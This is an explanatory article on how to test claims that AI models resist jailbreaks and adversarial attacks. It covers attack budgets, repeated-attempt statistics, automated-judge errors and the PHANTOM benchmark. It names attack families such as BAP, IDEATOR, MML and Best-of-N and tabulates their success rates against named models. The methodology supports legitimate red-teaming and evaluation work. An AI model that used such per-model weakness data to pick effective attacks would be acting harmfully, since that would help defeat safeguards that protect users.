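Even a strong adaptive test can't prove that a defence is robust. If the attack fails, how much that supports the defence depends on how strong the attack was. Running the same attack on an undefended model helps, because if it fails there too, its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

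### What a sound test states

Researchers testing a robustness claim should state what the attacker can change, such as the wording, the pixels or the weights, and by how much. If they don't state the limit on pixel changes, readers may assume that the defence also holds against larger changes. They should also state what the attack requires, because omitting this makes the attack look stronger than it is. Concept Score Relearning, for example, needs the original, unerased model.

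The result also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs an AI assistant a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without these details and 95 per cent with them, so testing only the uninformed attack would have overstated MELON's robustness. But their search against the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a hosted service can keep private, so those success rates may be higher than an ordinary customer could achieve.

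An attack's budget is the number of queries if it targets the input, or the number of training steps if it targets the weights. Meta-unlearning looked strong after 50 steps of harmful fine-tuning and much weaker after 300, so reporting only the shorter run would have overstated its robustness. An attack can also look better than other attacks just because it had a larger budget.

A test should also report over-refusal and ordinary performance, because a useless model can look robust. Likewise, an attack can look more effective than it is if it leaves the model unable to give useful answers.

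A test can also overstate an attack's success if its prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten prompts about political activities, answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable prompts is behaving properly, but the earlier study would have counted its answers as successful attacks.

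### How many attempts?

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, so the attacker has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A service could truthfully claim to stop 98.5 per cent of attempts and still fail against most people who try 100 times.

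Real attempts are not independent, which can make the true chance of success higher or lower. Suppose that 15 prompts in every 1,000 always work and the others never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1.5 per cent chance of success, while someone who tries 100 different prompts has about a 78 per cent chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, and one whose account is closed after ten attempts will do worse.

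Comparisons between attacks can be meaningless if the attacks are given unequal numbers of attempts. The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 89 per cent on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for GCG, an older attack that optimises text. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack generated 392 responses to each prompt and used the one that scored as most harmful, while GCG generated only one. If each of 392 independent responses had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 98 per cent.

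They also tested repetition alone. They sent plain harmful prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes responses more varied. For 83 per cent of the prompts, a judge rated at least one response as harmful. In the earlier study, the same prompts had succeeded 31 per cent of the time with one response each, and the best of 17 specially designed attacks had reached 88 per cent. The figures are not exactly comparable because the judges differed, but a new attack that uses many attempts should at least have to beat simple repetition.

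#### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successful attacks also leaves some uncertainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and it works equally well for failed attacks. After *n* independent trials with no successes, the upper limit on the true rate is:

$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

If none of 500 attack trials succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate at 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05) is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6 per cent. If the true rate were that high, 500 failures in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker would then have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Zero successes in 500 trials therefore can't rule out a serious weakness.

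The limit is higher if the trials are related. If the 500 prompts were variations on 10 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeeded or failed together, there would be only 10 independent trials and the upper limit would be about 26 per cent. In either case, the calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker can look for a different kind.

It also assumes that the test would have detected every success, which depends on the judge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly a medical trial looked for harm before accepting that it found none.

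### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Refusal-phrase matching, image classifiers and human checks can give different results for the same output. Phrase matching counts irrelevant answers as successes, and it can miss a harmful answer that begins with an apology.

Human review cut RISE's success rate on DALL·E 3 by more than half during the search phase. The gap between a judge's scores and human review can be even larger if an attack program learns from those scores, because it may learn to fool the judge. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran older attacks on image generators, one succeeded every time according to an automatic detector but never according to their calibrated judge.

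*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks automated judges against 6,642 human labels of text models' responses. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, went from the highest measured success rate to the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

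That accuracy figure probably understates how accurate the judges would be in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals. But these flagged responses determine an attack's reported success rate. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them disagreed with the human labels.

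Judges can also miss harmful answers, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing features such as an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Text designed to fool the judge made some judges miss every harmful answer.

#### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate:

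$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Here *a* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful (its recall), and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful.

As an invented example, suppose two vision-language models each receive 1,000 attacks, and the judge counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase. Model A gives 200 harmful answers and Model B gives 300, so A is safer. A often declines by describing the picture and offering a safe alternative, without a stock refusal, so the judge wrongly counts 25 per cent of its harmless answers as harmful. B usually refuses bluntly, so the judge makes this mistake with only 2 per cent of its harmless answers. But B often apologises before it complies, so the judge detects only 60 per cent of its harmful answers, compared with 90 per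 cent of A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful answers the judge caught | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless answers it counted as harmful | 200 | 14 |
| True success rate | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Measured success rate | 38.0% | 19.4% |

Model A is safer but appears about twice as vulnerable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In this example, the correction would give 18 per cent for both models, because it leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed.

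Estimating each model's true rate requires both of the judge's error rates for that model. For A, the estimate is (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20. To find these error rates, people have to label samples of both the answers the judge flagged and those it classified as harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, since its error rates can differ between them.

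### Shared collections of attacks

A shared collection of attacks lets researchers compare models without building new attacks for each one. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides 47,524 attacks on vision-language models, each with an image and a text prompt. The attacks cover 55 narrow types of harm and are based on 7,826 harmful goals, most of them from four earlier benchmarks. The researchers generated the attacks using six open models, then tested samples on nine open and six commercial models.

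The researchers used five families of attack. BAP changes the image and text together, and IDEATOR works over several turns of conversation. MML, FC Attack and CSDJ put harmful requests inside images. For each family, they selected 1,100 attacks, 20 for each type of harm, and used the same selection and automated judge for every model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for four models, with a simple average across the families.

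| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.0 | 27.4 | 96.1 | 18.9 | 51.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 30.5 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 56.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6 | 32.6 | 2.8 | 63.5 | 74.8 | 43.5 |

Gemma and the two Claude models have almost the same average but very different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted MML far better than Opus 4.6 did, but was much more vulnerable to BAP and IDEATOR. A test with only one of these attack families could have made either Claude model look safer, depending on the family chosen. The average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose between methods, because at least one family succeeded about three-quarters of the time or more against each of these models.

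The comparison isn't completely fair, even with the same attacks and judge. Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty responses, which probably came from content filters, as failed attacks. The Claude models returned more of these than the GPT models did, so the results partly compare commercial services rather than the models alone. The researchers also warn that their judge can make mistakes, especially when an answer is only partly harmful, and that its scores are better for comparing models than for measuring absolute harm.

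PHANTOM cannot replace an adaptive test, because nobody adjusted its attacks after seeing how the commercial models responded. The 2.8 per cent success rate of MML against Claude Opus 4.7 might mean that Anthropic fixed the underlying weakness, or only that the model or a filter recognised that style of attack. Someone would have to modify the attacks and try again to find out. Developers can also train on a public collection of attacks, so low success rates may become less meaningful over time.

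High success rates are more informative than low ones because, if the judge is right, they show that a model is vulnerable even to attacks not tailored to it. A developer could use PHANTOM to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. The collection contains only attacks with harmful goals, so the developer would need a separate set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

### Which test for which claim?

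For every claim in the table, the report should also state the attacker's access and budget, how people checked the judge, and the effect on harmless requests and ordinary performance.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The model resists known attacks | A fixed collection with several families of attack |
| Model A is safer than Model B | Attacks adapted to each model with equal budgets, and the judge's error rates for each |
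| Refusals hold against adversarial images | New images optimised on the defended model, including some with no limit on pixel changes |
| An image generator no longer contains a concept | Attacks on the text, the text vectors and the starting noise, plus fine-tuning, with a model that never learned the concept for comparison |
| A safeguard survives further training | Harmless and harmful fine-tuning with varied data and settings, measured at several numbers of steps |
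| A hosted service blocks forbidden content | Adaptive search through the same route that customers use, with a stated number of calls |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed | About 3,000 independent attempts with no success, for 95 per cent confidence |
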